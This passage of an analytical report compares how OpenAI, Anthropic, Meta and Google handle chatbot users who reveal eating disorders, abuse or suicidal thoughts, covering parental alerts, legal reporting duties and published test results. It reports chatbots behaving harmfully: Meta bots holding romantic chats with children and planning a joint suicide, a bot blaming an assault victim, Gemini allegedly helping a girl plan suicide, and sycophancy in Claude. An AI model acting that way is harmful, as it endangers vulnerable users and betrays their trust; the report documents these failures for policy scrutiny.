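The company's rules prohibit such characters, but a user who talked to one about food might not have triggered the suicide pop-up. Since November 2025, minors have had no open-ended chats in which they could encounter these characters. Adults still have them, and many people with anorexia are adults. The patients' average age was 18 or older in all but one of the studies for which Lai and colleagues list it.

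### OpenAI's rules, 2023 to 2026

By March 2023, three months before the first of these tests, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited content that promotes eating disorders. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) still listed this ban alongside those on promoting suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's content rules thus treated all three alike, although only self-harm could lead to an alert at the time. A ban on promotion also applies more clearly to someone making pro-anorexia posts than to a girl asking about her own meals, who is not promoting anything.

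The next rule, in September 2025, reduced content about "extreme beauty ideals", along with viral challenges and some kinds of roleplay, for teenagers whose accounts were linked to a parent's. By October, OpenAI described this as part of the version of ChatGPT for any user it identified as under 18. A parent may be able to switch off the sensitive-content filter, although other protections for teenagers remain.

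The Under-18 Principles of December 2025 explicitly cover body image and disordered eating. On these subjects, the model should offer safer alternatives and point teenagers to offline support, which are level 1 and level 2 responses.

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), published that March, gave other companies ready-made classifier instructions. One of the six categories was "harmful body ideals and behaviors", but none covered suicide or self-harm. By then OpenAI clearly thought software could sort messages about bodies and eating accurately enough to be useful, though spotting harmful content is easier than judging whether the writer is ill.

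On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced additional notifications to parents "related to eating disorders". According to OpenAI's help page, a parent with a linked account may receive a notification when specially trained reviewers see behaviour that might be linked to disordered eating and "could signal a health concern". As with self-harm, a person therefore checks each case before OpenAI notifies the parent.

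This wording is looser than the trigger for self-harm, which requires a "serious" concern. A teenager does not have to say, or even believe, that she has an eating disorder, which makes sense for an illness that people often hide or deny. However, on the same page OpenAI describes all its notifications as being for serious concerns about a teenager's safety, so reviewers may apply a stricter standard in practice. OpenAI gives no examples, so a parent can't tell whether a month of anxious questions about food would trigger an alert.

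The eating disorder alerts also cover less of the product. They apply only to ordinary chats, not to Work, which can run code and browse websites for the user, or to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A teenager who used Work to research and plan a dangerous diet would not trigger an alert. An adult would not trigger one anywhere in ChatGPT, because Trusted Contact covers only suicide. A linked teenager with anorexia loses this protection when ChatGPT identifies her as 18, even if she is still ill.

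### What Common Sense Media wants to know

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Jenny Radesky welcomed the idea of a separate experience for teenagers, but held back their judgement until they could test it. Torney isn't a reflexive critic of the company, having praised its instructions for developers in March. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, list what OpenAI had not disclosed:

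- how well it detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age;
- how many parents and teenagers have linked their accounts;
- how long an alert takes to reach a parent;
- how often the system fails to send an alert that it should have sent.

The second question may matter most. Torney and Radesky think that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. A girl who is hiding an eating disorder has a particular reason not to link her account. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Associated Press that the aim was to make the service safe even for families who don't use the controls (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). Better replies can serve that aim, but they don't alert anyone.

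Speed probably matters less here than for suicide, since a day's delay rarely changes the course of an eating disorder. Missed cases are a bigger worry. Torney and Radesky warn that unreliable alerts could give parents a false sense of safety. For example, a mother who has noticed her daughter losing weight might be reassured because ChatGPT has sent no alert.

In the system cards for its models, OpenAI has begun to publish tests of how the models handle difficult conversations with under-18s, including ones about eating disorders. These tests could show whether the replies have improved since 2025, but they don't answer any of the four questions.

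### When to tell a parent

The case for telling a parent early is that eating disorders progress slowly. If OpenAI waited until a teenager's life was in immediate danger, her parents would lose months in which they could have taken her to a doctor. Few people with eating disorders get treatment, and a teenager who hides the illness from her family may have described how she eats only to a chatbot.

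That is also the main argument against an alert. If she learns that ChatGPT may report her, she may stop mentioning food, unlink her account or move to a forum where people will encourage her. She would then lose any good advice ChatGPT was giving her, including suggestions to talk to someone. A company can accept this risk with suicide because the user may otherwise die that night. With an eating disorder, it is usually risking her trust to prevent harm that is months or years away, and the alert may not work. A parent who polices every meal in response, or who has been criticising her weight all along, could make things worse.

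The scale of the false-alarm problem also differs. Chan and colleagues cite an eating disorder prevalence of about 8% among women in Western countries. At that rate, 80 of every 1,000 teenage girls with linked accounts would have an eating disorder. Because so many teenagers write about dieting, software might flag 60% of those 80 but also 10% of the other 920 (both rates are invented). It would then flag 48 girls correctly and 92 wrongly, so about a third of the flags would be right.

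That is better than the one in eight in the earlier suicide example, even with a much less accurate classifier, because eating disorders are far more common than explicit suicidal planning. But reviewers would have to read 140 cases per 1,000 users instead of about 11. The 8% probably also overstates the share of teenagers who are currently ill and write about it to ChatGPT, so the real proportion of correct flags would be lower. This is a good reason to have people check the flags, and to look for a pattern over several weeks rather than rely on one message about a diet.

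On balance, OpenAI was right to add the alerts, and because eating disorders develop slowly, it has time to make them less of a betrayal. ChatGPT could tell a teenager that it is worried, suggest that she speak to a parent or another adult herself, and warn her that OpenAI may contact her parent if the signs continue. Adults with a Trusted Contact already get a similar warning before anyone is told about a suicidal crisis, which is far more urgent.

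For adults, the argument about lost trust is weaker than the present rules imply. Trusted Contact is voluntary, so extending it to eating disorders would expose only people who had asked for it. Someone who has recovered from anorexia may know that she won't want help if she relapses, and could decide while she is well that a friend should hear about it anyway.

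## Abuse: what happens when a user reports being harmed

In August 2026, OpenAI began alerting parents about eating disorders as well as self-harm, but it has announced no such alert for a teenager who writes that someone is hurting her. The company acts much more forcefully when the user is the abuser. It bans users who upload sexual images of a child to ChatGPT and sends a report that can reach the police. When a child tells ChatGPT about such abuse, OpenAI commits under its published rules to little more than a sympathetic reply and a suggestion of where to get help.

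A chatbot can also cause the harm itself, for example by drawing a child into sexual role-play. The company controls the chatbot, so it can stop the harm without telling anyone.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

American law requires online services to report certain sexual crimes against children to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports on to law enforcement. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a service must report as soon as reasonably possible once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to such a crime. The duty originally covered crimes involving sexual images of children. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) added child sex trafficking and enticement (persuading a child into sexual activity, typically online). Reporting a crime that someone seems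 to be planning is optional, according to PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers*.

The 2024 act raised the maximum fine for a first deliberate failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users. However, the U.S. Code (2022) doesn't require companies to monitor their users, and a company that doesn't may have nothing to report.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images and using a classifier to find new ones. Staff review what the classifier flags. OpenAI says it reports every upload and every request for such material, and immediately bans the account.

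OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597, or about 700 a day, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Abuse may not have grown as fast, because ChatGPT gained users over the same period and OpenAI may send several reports about one person. The 2026 reports concerned 126,226 pieces of content, about one per report, which suggests that most began with a particular upload or request and few with a child describing what had happened to her.

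The federal duty could still cover some children's disclosures, because it depends on what the company knows and doesn't require an image. The table gives the most natural reading of the duty for five messages a child might write, assuming the company has actual knowledge of them. The company may not have actual knowledge of a message that only software has processed.

| What the child writes | Must the company report it to NCMEC? |
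|---|---|
| A relative takes sexual photographs of her | Yes |
| An adult she met online is pressing her to meet for sex | Yes, as enticement |
| Someone is selling her for sex | Yes, as trafficking |
| A relative touches her sexually but takes no pictures | Probably not |
| Her father hits her | No |

OpenAI says it also reports "child endangerment", which could include the fourth message, but its description of the policy is mainly about users who seek or share illegal material.

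The policy could penalise a victim. Suppose a fifteen-year-old uploads a sexual picture of herself that an ex-boyfriend is passing around, and asks ChatGPT how to get it removed. OpenAI says it bans and reports any user who uploads such an image, with no stated exception for the child in it. The report might help her, since it can identify the victim as well as the offender, but she could lose her account. By contrast, Congress's 2024 act protects a child from most lawsuits and criminal charges if she sends NCMEC an image of herself.

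### What OpenAI promises a user who discloses abuse

In its main public accounts of how it protects users, OpenAI describes no response stronger than a referral for domestic violence, sexual assault or child abuse. Those accounts include the child exploitation post, the October 2025 safety overview, the December 2025 announcement of its rules for teenagers, the help page on parental controls and the description of Trusted Contact. The one possible exception is reports to NCMEC, which would cover only some sexual abuse of children.

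The December announcement comes closest to addressing a child in danger at home. OpenAI's instruction to refer teenagers at imminent risk to emergency services or a crisis line should cover a girl whose father is threatening her as she types. But the announcement's list of subjects that call for extra care does not include abuse by someone else.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises users of all ages "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". A woman planning to leave a violent husband could reasonably expect this to include how to find a shelter or apply for a protective order. Character.AI's guidelines don't describe how to respond to a victim.

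State laws also do little for users who report abuse. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve laws require a protocol for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Several add eating disorders, severe emotional crises or violence to others. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Tobey and colleagues describe no duty specific to users who are being abused. A terrified user might count as in a severe emotional crisis, but one who calmly mentions that her husband hits her probably would not.

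For adults, a referral may be about the right level of escalation. A woman who lives with a violent partner could be in more danger if the police arrive because of a chat, and she usually knows far more about that risk than a reviewer. She might benefit most from a specialist hotline and a reminder that her partner may be able to read her chat history. The case for going further is stronger for children, who often can't leave home or make a private phone call.

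### Requests to keep a secret

OpenAI's rules for teenagers call for extra care with "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior". The phrase most naturally refers to a teenager's own behavior, such as taking drugs, but it could also cover what an adult is doing to her. Abusers often demand secrecy, so a girl may ask ChatGPT how to explain a bruise to her teacher without getting her father into trouble. Under this rule, ChatGPT should be wary of writing the excuse and should encourage her to tell someone she trusts.

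The rule could hurt her if ChatGPT applied it too broadly. She may have good reason to hide the conversation from her father, or to keep quiet about a plan to stay with her aunt. ChatGPT would need to help her keep secrets from the person who hurts her while discouraging her from keeping them from everyone. The rule governs only ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI doesn't say that a request for help keeping secrets would lead a reviewer to contact anyone.

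### Two tests of how chatbots reply

Within weeks of its launch, ChatGPT could refer victims of abuse to services. Ayers, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Responses to Public Health Questions*, asked it 23 questions on 19 December 2022, each in a new session. Two of the researchers judged that 21 answers (91%) were based on evidence, but that only five (22%) named a specific resource.

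Three of the questions concerned violence. ChatGPT named services when the user said "I was raped" or "I am being abused", and its answer to the second listed hotlines for domestic violence, sexual assault and child abuse. It named none when the user wrote that her husband had beaten her up, which is worrying because many victims describe what happened without calling it abuse. Three questions are too few to establish a rate, and one answer to each can't show how much ChatGPT's replies varied. The test is also nearly four years old, so its value is mainly historical.

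Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, ran a broader test of 25 popular chatbots. One researcher posed as a teenager in three scenarios: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the resulting 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had written the replies.

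| | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate replies | 25 (83%) | 10 (22%) |
| Recognised that the teenager needed professional care | 27 (90%) | 18 (40%) |
| Referred her to a specific resource | 22 (73%) | 5 (11%) |

Companion chatbots, the products that invite the most personal confidences, gave a referral in about one conversation in nine. The study's second measure was recognising the need for "escalation", which here meant advice to seek care, at most a level 2 response. The test did not require any chatbot to alert anyone.

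The article reports no separate figures for sexual assault, only that ratings were "comparable" across the three scenarios. If the assault conversations matched the overall average, about nine of the 25 would have included a referral. But with so few conversations per scenario, a difference of 20 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. The researchers analysed their data between March and July 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental alerts and Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats, so current products may do better.

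### Chatbots that harm children themselves

One chatbot in that test told the teenager who reported a sexual assault, "I fear your actions may have attracted unwanted attention", according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. Blaming her adds to the harm, and a real teenager might not tell anyone else.

Kentucky alleges that Character.AI exposes children to sexual conduct and exploitation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Character.AI usually answers that it takes safety seriously and labels its characters as fictional, but the label does little to protect a child if the sexual messages themselves cause the harm.

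Companies mostly address this danger through content rules. OpenAI bans sexual role-play involving minors and forbids other developers from using its models to build sexually explicit tools for minors. Only eight of the 15 companion chatbots Brewster and colleagues examined had a policy on sexual content, compared with nine of the ten general assistants. California's companion-chatbot law requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep some sexual content from users they know are minors.

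These are level 1 and level 3 responses, and they suit a danger the company can switch off. But a child who has already had months of sexual conversations may need help, and her parents may not know about them. The federal reporting duty probably doesn't cover her case, because the enticement offence is written for human offenders. A company also has a reason not to voluntarily report harm done by its own product.

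### Why teachers must report abuse and chatbots need not

Every American state requires certain people to report suspected child abuse to the authorities. These "mandated reporters" typically include teachers, doctors, social workers and therapists. In California, people in listed occupations must make a report when they learn through their work of a child they reasonably suspect is a victim. They don't need proof, because the authorities investigate.

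Legislatures usually extend the duty to report abuse by naming another occupation. On 6 October 2025, a week before signing SB 243, Governor Newsom approved California's *Assembly Bill No. 653* (2025), which added talent agents, managers and coaches. By 2015 six states, including California, had listed computer technicians, presumably because they may find abusive images on a customer's machine. These laws impose duties on people in particular occupations, so a chatbot doesn't legally count as a therapist even if a teenager uses it as one.

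Some states impose the duty on more people. Alabama's list ends with anyone "called upon to render aid or medical assistance to any child", according to RAINN, an American organisation that supports survivors of sexual violence. A lawyer could argue that a child who asks ChatGPT for help has called upon OpenAI to render aid. That argument seems weak if only software has read her message, but stronger if an employee has read it too.

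No court is known to have made a chatbot or its maker a mandated reporter, and no bill that would do so is widely known. Such a bill may well exist, since state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

The nearest proposal concerns users who threaten others. In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, the law professor Anat Lior suggests a narrow duty to warn that would apply only after software has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the case. In one case Lior discusses, OpenAI suspended a user in June 2025 over disturbing conversations but didn't tell the police because it saw no evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm.

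OpenAI's alerts prioritize self-harm over child abuse, which is almost the reverse of the law for psychotherapists. Psychotherapists must report suspected child abuse. They have no universal duty to report self-harm, LAist noted, although they must intervene if a client is at immediate risk. OpenAI may alert a parent to self-harm, but it has announced no general procedure for telling anyone when a child discloses abuse.

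There are good reasons not to apply the therapist's rule to every chat. A teacher can see the child and ask careful questions over several weeks, but an account of abuse in a chat may be a short story, an exaggerated complaint or a message from an adult posing as a child. OpenAI may not know the user's real name or address. A report can also bring investigators to a family that has done nothing wrong, and a teenager who fears this may stop confiding in anyone.

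Most of these objections are weaker once a trained reviewer has read the conversation. OpenAI's reviewers already read some teenagers' chats because of possible self-harm, and some of those teenagers will also have described abuse. Requiring a report to child protection services when a reviewer finds a credible account of abuse would need no new monitoring. The requirement would miss most victims, because few of their chats would reach a reviewer, but it would make it harder for a company to ignore child abuse that its reviewers had read about.

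### When the parent who receives the alert is the abuser

Reports of child abuse normally go to a public authority, partly because a parent may be responsible, but OpenAI's self-harm alerts go to the parent. If a fifteen-year-old has linked her ChatGPT account to her father's and writes that he has beaten her again and that she wants to die, the alert could go to him.

1. OpenAI's software flags her message, and a reviewer decides that the danger is serious.
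2. The only person OpenAI can alert through parental controls is her father, because a teenager can link to just one parent.
3. He receives a short message saying that she may be at risk of self-harm. It doesn't quote the chat, but he can take her phone and read what she wrote about him.

If the reviewer sends the alert, Leah's father may beat her again that night, but without it, she has a hotline number and nobody around her knows she is suicidal. OpenAI doesn't explain in its October 2025 overview how reviewers should choose. It does mention sharing information with emergency responders, which would be a much better option here if her life were in immediate danger.

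California's legislators faced the same problem. The April 2026 version of the bill that became Adam's Law would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 24 hours of a child's suicidal message, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Woman says chatbot pushed her son to suicide* (2026). The signed version makes an exception for children whom the notice would endanger. Under that exception, a company need only connect Leah to a helpline, so it could comply without telling any adult who knows her.

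This exception works only if the company knows about the abuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers confirm a serious risk of self-harm for 1,000 teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. The linked parent abuses 100 of them, and 40 of those 100 have told ChatGPT. Reviewers could withhold those 40 alerts, but the other 60 would still go to abusers. Ending all alerts would spare those 60 teenagers but leave 900 other parents uninformed, many of whom might have helped. Teenagers who trigger alerts may also be more likely than teenagers in general to have an abusive parent, because abuse can make a child suicidal.

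OpenAI could make fewer such mistakes by asking the teenager, before it sends an alert, whether telling this parent would be safe. Some would object only out of embarrassment, so an objection should prompt the reviewer to look for signs of abuse and consider telling someone else, rather than automatically cancel the alert.

When a parent is the abuser, the alert has to go to someone else. Congress allowed for this situation in the 2024 act, which lets a parent report abusive images on a child's behalf unless that parent helped to make them. It also lets a mandated reporter act for the child. ChatGPT could similarly let a teenager name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to receive the alert in such cases. An abusive father might be watching when the teenager links the accounts, so the teenager would need to be able to name that adult later without his knowing.

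## Published rules at Anthropic, Meta and Google

In July 2026 Meta began alerting some parents when a teenager appeared to have discussed suicide with its chatbot, Meta AI. It also plans to contact emergency services about suicidal users, including adults. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, promise to show suicidal users a helpline but leave them to contact it themselves. All three companies promise less for eating disorders than for suicide, and none of their main safety posts covers users who report that someone is abusing them.

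### Anthropic: a helpline banner for adults

Anthropic published its main account of these safeguards in December 2025. If a user mentions suicide or self-harm, Claude should respond with compassion and direct them to a helpline, a professional or someone they trust. A classifier also scans conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer site. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner offers ways to call a helpline or chat with a trained person. ThroughLine supplies the helplines from its directory, which covers more than 170 countries.

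The classifier is separate from Claude, so the banner can appear even when Claude replies badly. Fiction about suicide and questions about helping someone else in distress also trigger it. These false alarms do little harm because users can quickly dismiss the banner, but they would do far more if each one sent a message to the user's family.

Someone in crisis can dismiss the banner just as easily. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, it then won't reappear for about two hours. A user whose conversation gets worse in that time may therefore not see the banner, although Claude can still suggest a helpline in its replies. The banner may also link to a free tool for writing a safety plan, a short guide to getting through moments of suicidal thinking. Anthropic says it doesn't send conversations to the helplines or to Koko, the non-profit that runs the tool. A helpline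 may contact someone else if a caller is in immediate danger, but the user has to call first.

Anthropic's undated protocol on suicide and self-harm, worded much like California's SB 243, allows for slightly more escalation. It mentions internal procedures for concerns reported by users or third parties. If a man reported that his sister was writing to Claude about suicide, Anthropic would assess how specific and imminent the risk was. That presumably involves an employee, but the company doesn't explain what might happen next. It describes no human review of chats that only the classifier has flagged.

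Anthropic's December account included the results of three tests of Claude's replies about suicide and self-harm. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A conversation of several exchanges | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation from an older Claude model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

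Opus 4.1 handled single messages almost perfectly but failed in nearly half of the longer scenarios. This supports the Raines' argument that testing with single prompts can miss serious weaknesses. The last test was deliberately hard because the older model had sometimes already replied badly, and Claude tends to stay consistent with earlier replies.

Anthropic designed the tests and decided what counted as appropriate. It ran them without the standing instructions Claude receives on Claude.ai, so Claude's replies on Claude.ai may have been better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, includes further wellbeing tests.

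Claude scored much lower on a similar test of sycophancy. When Opus 4.5 took over older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, it corrected course only 10% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 91% for suicide and self-harm, because Anthropic had not selected the sycophancy conversations for bad replies and many may have needed little correction. But Anthropic still saw significant room for improvement. Sycophancy can damage a user's practical reasoning even when it doesn't put her life at risk.

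### When Claude may end a chat, and when Anthropic closes an account

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end abusive or harmful conversations. ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being* (2025) explains that this came out of work on whether AI models might have welfare. Anthropic directs Claude not to use the ability when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. OpenAI's rule against quitting conversations about mental health is broader because it applies even when the danger isn't imminent.

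Anthropic's exception works only if Claude recognises the danger. Claude could end a chat with a desperate user who is hurling insults but has not mentioned suicide. This should be rare, since Claude is supposed to try several times to redirect the conversation first.

Anthropic doesn't allow minors on Claude.ai. Users must confirm that they are 18 or over. If a user mentions being younger, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables it if it confirms that the user is under 18. In December 2025 the company was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor.

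A fifteen-year-old who tells Claude her age and says she wants to die should get a sympathetic reply and the banner, but she may then lose her account. Closing it would be a level 3 response to her age rather than to the danger she is in. Anthropic doesn't describe any extra help for her before the account closes or any attempt to reach her parents. An age limit is reasonable for a company that hasn't built a service for teenagers, but Anthropic could at least include a helpline number in the account-closure message.

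### Anthropic on eating disorders and dependence

In an announcement of grants for wellbeing research, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude could make the same mistake as Tessa and give ordinary diet advice to a user who has shown a history of disordered eating. Anthropic says it is working on safeguards to identify such conversations. This aim is at level 1, and Anthropic doesn't commit in this example to referring the user to anyone.

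The Decoder reports that Anthropic researchers found emotional attachment to the AI in about one in 1,200 interactions, and reliance or dependency in about one in 2,500. They treated both as factors that make Claude more likely to undermine a user's control over her own life. Anthropic's December account covers sycophancy but sets out no response to a user who has become dependent on Claude.

Anthropic detects and reports child sexual abuse images that users upload. A child who describes abuse in words may not trigger a report, as is also the case at OpenAI.

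### Meta: from permitted flirtation to alerts

Meta's strict rules for teenagers followed a Reuters report by Horwitz, published on 14 August 2025. *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed that an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", had allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. The document applied to Meta AI and to chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Horwitz found that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them.

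The Washington Post then reported that Meta's chatbots had coached users of teenagers' accounts on suicide. In one case, a chatbot planned a joint suicide and raised it again in later conversations, according to MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training*. Meta acknowledged that it had allowed its chatbots to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and romance with teenagers.

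By the end of August 2025, Meta had announced that it would train its chatbots to stop discussing sensitive subjects such as self-harm with teenagers. The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) reports that the chatbots would direct teenagers who raised these subjects to professional support. Reuters' *Meta curbs AI flirty chats, self-harm talk with teens* (2025) adds that Meta temporarily limited teenagers' access to some AI characters, which are chatbots with their own personalities.

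Such a rule could cut a teenager off just after she discloses suicidal thoughts, and Meta has since softened it. Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (October 2025) bars the company's characters from encouraging self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, and from "age-inappropriate" discussions of them. By July 2026 Meta was using feedback from more than 75 clinicians to make Meta AI acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly.

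Meta's October rules put disordered eating at level 2, alongside suicide and self-harm, because its AI characters should direct teenagers to expert help when appropriate. In the same month, Meta promised that from early 2026 parents would be able to block their children's chats with AI characters, but not with the main assistant (Associated Press, 2025).

In January 2026 Meta went further and announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) reports that the pause also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software judged to be teenagers. Like Character.AI's ban, this level 3 measure removed the chatbots most likely to imitate a friend or partner, but Meta AI remained available.

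### Meta's alerts to parents and plans for emergency calls

Meta first tried alerts on Instagram searches. Ortutay (2026) reported in February that Instagram would tell parents if their child repeatedly searched for terms clearly associated with suicide or self-harm. *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (ABC News, 2026) reports that on 16 July Meta extended the alerts to conversations with Meta AI.

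Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) describes how these alerts work. A dedicated AI system looks for references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and staff review every chat it flags before Meta alerts a parent. If the teenager's meaning is ambiguous, Meta sends the alert. Only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools receive the alerts. They began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta promised to offer them worldwide by the end of 2026.

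Meta's rule for ambiguous cases is looser than OpenAI's, which requires a reviewer to think the concern is serious. Suppose Meta's reviewers can't tell whether the teenagers in 100 chats are at risk, and 20 of them are (both numbers are invented). Meta would alert all 100 families and frighten 80 of them needlessly. That may be justified when the danger is suicide and the parent is safe to tell. But Meta's post describes no exception for a teenager whose parent is abusing her, and an ambiguous message is weak grounds for risking an alert to an abusive parent.

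Meta says it will review chats manually while it improves its detection, which suggests that software might eventually send alerts on its own. That would spare teenagers from having a stranger read their chats, but it would also remove the only person who might notice, for example, that a girl's suicidal message was about her father.

Beyond its parental alerts, Meta is building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk of suicide. It already contacts them about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and did so more than 19,000 times in 2025. OpenAI objects to such reports on privacy grounds. The objection has some force because a chat is more private than a Facebook post, but that privacy also means no friend will see the chat and call for help.

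If Meta launches the system, it will reach adults who have no trusted friend to nominate and so can't use ChatGPT's Trusted Contact. But these adults will have no say in whether strangers come to their door, so the trigger needs to be narrow. Meta's wording, "imminent risk of taking their own life", is appropriately narrow. Applying the ambiguity rule from the parental alerts to emergency calls would be a mistake.

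Meta's new alerts to parents cover only suicide and self-harm. Meta AI should direct a teenager with an eating disorder to sources of help, but her parents won't get an alert. OpenAI added a parental alert for eating disorders a month later.

### Google: a helpline that stays on the screen

*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, April 2026) describes how Gemini responds when a conversation suggests a possible suicide or self-harm crisis. Gemini shows a panel from which the user can call, text or chat with a hotline in one step. The panel stays available for the rest of the conversation, which is better than Anthropic's banner for someone who ignores the first offer of help and later changes her mind. Google also promised $30 million over three years to crisis hotlines around the world, which matters because a referral doesn't help if nobody answers.

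Jones Bell and Richardson don't limit the panel to an age group. They don't mention human review, alerts to anyone else, eating disorders or users who report abuse.

For minors, however, Google has the clearest rule on emotional dependence. Gemini should not act like a companion, claim to be human, express needs or use language that simulates intimacy. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* also bars its models from claiming to be sentient or simulating romance with young users. These are level 1 rules about what Gemini may write. They may prevent some attachments, but they don't help a teenager who has already withdrawn from her friends.

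In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, the parents of a girl called "Emma" allege that she began using Gemini on a school laptop at 13, planned her suicide with it, and got its help hiding her feelings from her family. CNA's *Google faces claims student used AI chat on US school laptop* reports that her parents learned of the danger only after the school's monitoring software flagged a document about her funeral. If that is accurate, the school's software flagged the danger and Google's did not, although the school's software also scanned her documents.

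The Straits Times reports in *US parents sue Google after their teen daughter discussed suicidal thoughts* that the daughter often used AI Mode, a chatbot feature in Google Search. Google says it is reviewing the parents' claims and has worked with medical experts on features that connect young people with support. It also says its AI search features now include the hotline protections from ordinary search. In the week of the suit, Google said it would turn Gemini off by default for school students' accounts, a level 3 measure, though schools that keep Google Search must still accept some AI features.

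Google may soon alert parents too. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026) describes unreleased text in Google's Android app telling a child that Gemini will notify a parent about "chats related to hurting yourself". Unreleased code doesn't always become a finished feature, and Gemini had no way to report chats to parents at the time. Schenck worries that the notice could stop teenagers from confiding in Gemini. Some probably would stop, but without the notice, a teenager might learn about the alerts only when her mother confronted her, and might then never confide in a chatbot again.

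Google is well placed to send alerts because many parents already manage their children's accounts through its Family Link service, whereas OpenAI had to persuade families to link their accounts. On 1 December, *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier* (Brooks, 2026) announced a Gemini-powered assistant that helps parents change settings and understand screen time.

### The companies compared

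The companies differ most over whether a person reads a suicidal user's chat and whether anyone outside the conversation finds out. This is partly because Meta already had supervised teenage accounts and a system for contacting emergency services, while Anthropic excludes minors and so has no parents to alert. But Anthropic could offer adults something like Trusted Contact, which requires only the user's consent and a team of reviewers.

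Numbers in the table refer to the six levels of response. "Not mentioned" means that the company's main safety post (Anthropic's from December 2025, Meta's from July 2026 or Google's from April 2026) has no such rule. Other policies may contain one.

| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, adults | 2: helpline banner (December 2025) | 6: emergency services, still in development (July 2026) | 2: hotline panel (April 2026) |
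| Suicide and self-harm, minors | 3: account closed because of age (December 2025) | 5: alert to a supervising parent; otherwise 2 (July 2026) | 2: hotline panel (April 2026); parental alerts apparently in development |
| Eating disorders | 1, as an aim: avoid diet advice that could harm a user with a history of disordered eating | Minors, 2: directed to expert help (August and October 2025). Adults: not mentioned | Not mentioned |
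| Abuse that a user reports | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Emotional dependence | Not mentioned | Minors, 3: AI characters withdrawn, at least temporarily (January 2026). Adults: not mentioned | Minors, 1: no simulated intimacy (April 2026). Adults: not mentioned |
| Does a person read chats flagged for suicide risk? | Not mentioned | Yes, before any alert to a parent | Not mentioned |
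| Does the company send the chat to a helpline? | Rule says no | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

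## What tests of deployed chatbots show

Companies that publish rules on suicide agree that a chatbot should not encourage it and should point suicidal users to help. In tests from 2026, general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude nearly always did both when a user first mentioned suicide, although many stopped suggesting help once the user declined it. Companion apps often did not refer users to help, and some encouraged suicide. The evidence on escalation is much weaker, because outsiders have tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents only in small, informal trials.

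### Companion apps in a simulated crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested companion apps and general assistants in the same simulated crises. Most of the team works for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator. They wrote two versions of each of six personas, who ranged from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. The persona was thinking about suicide in the "ideation" version and had a plan for it in the "planning" version.

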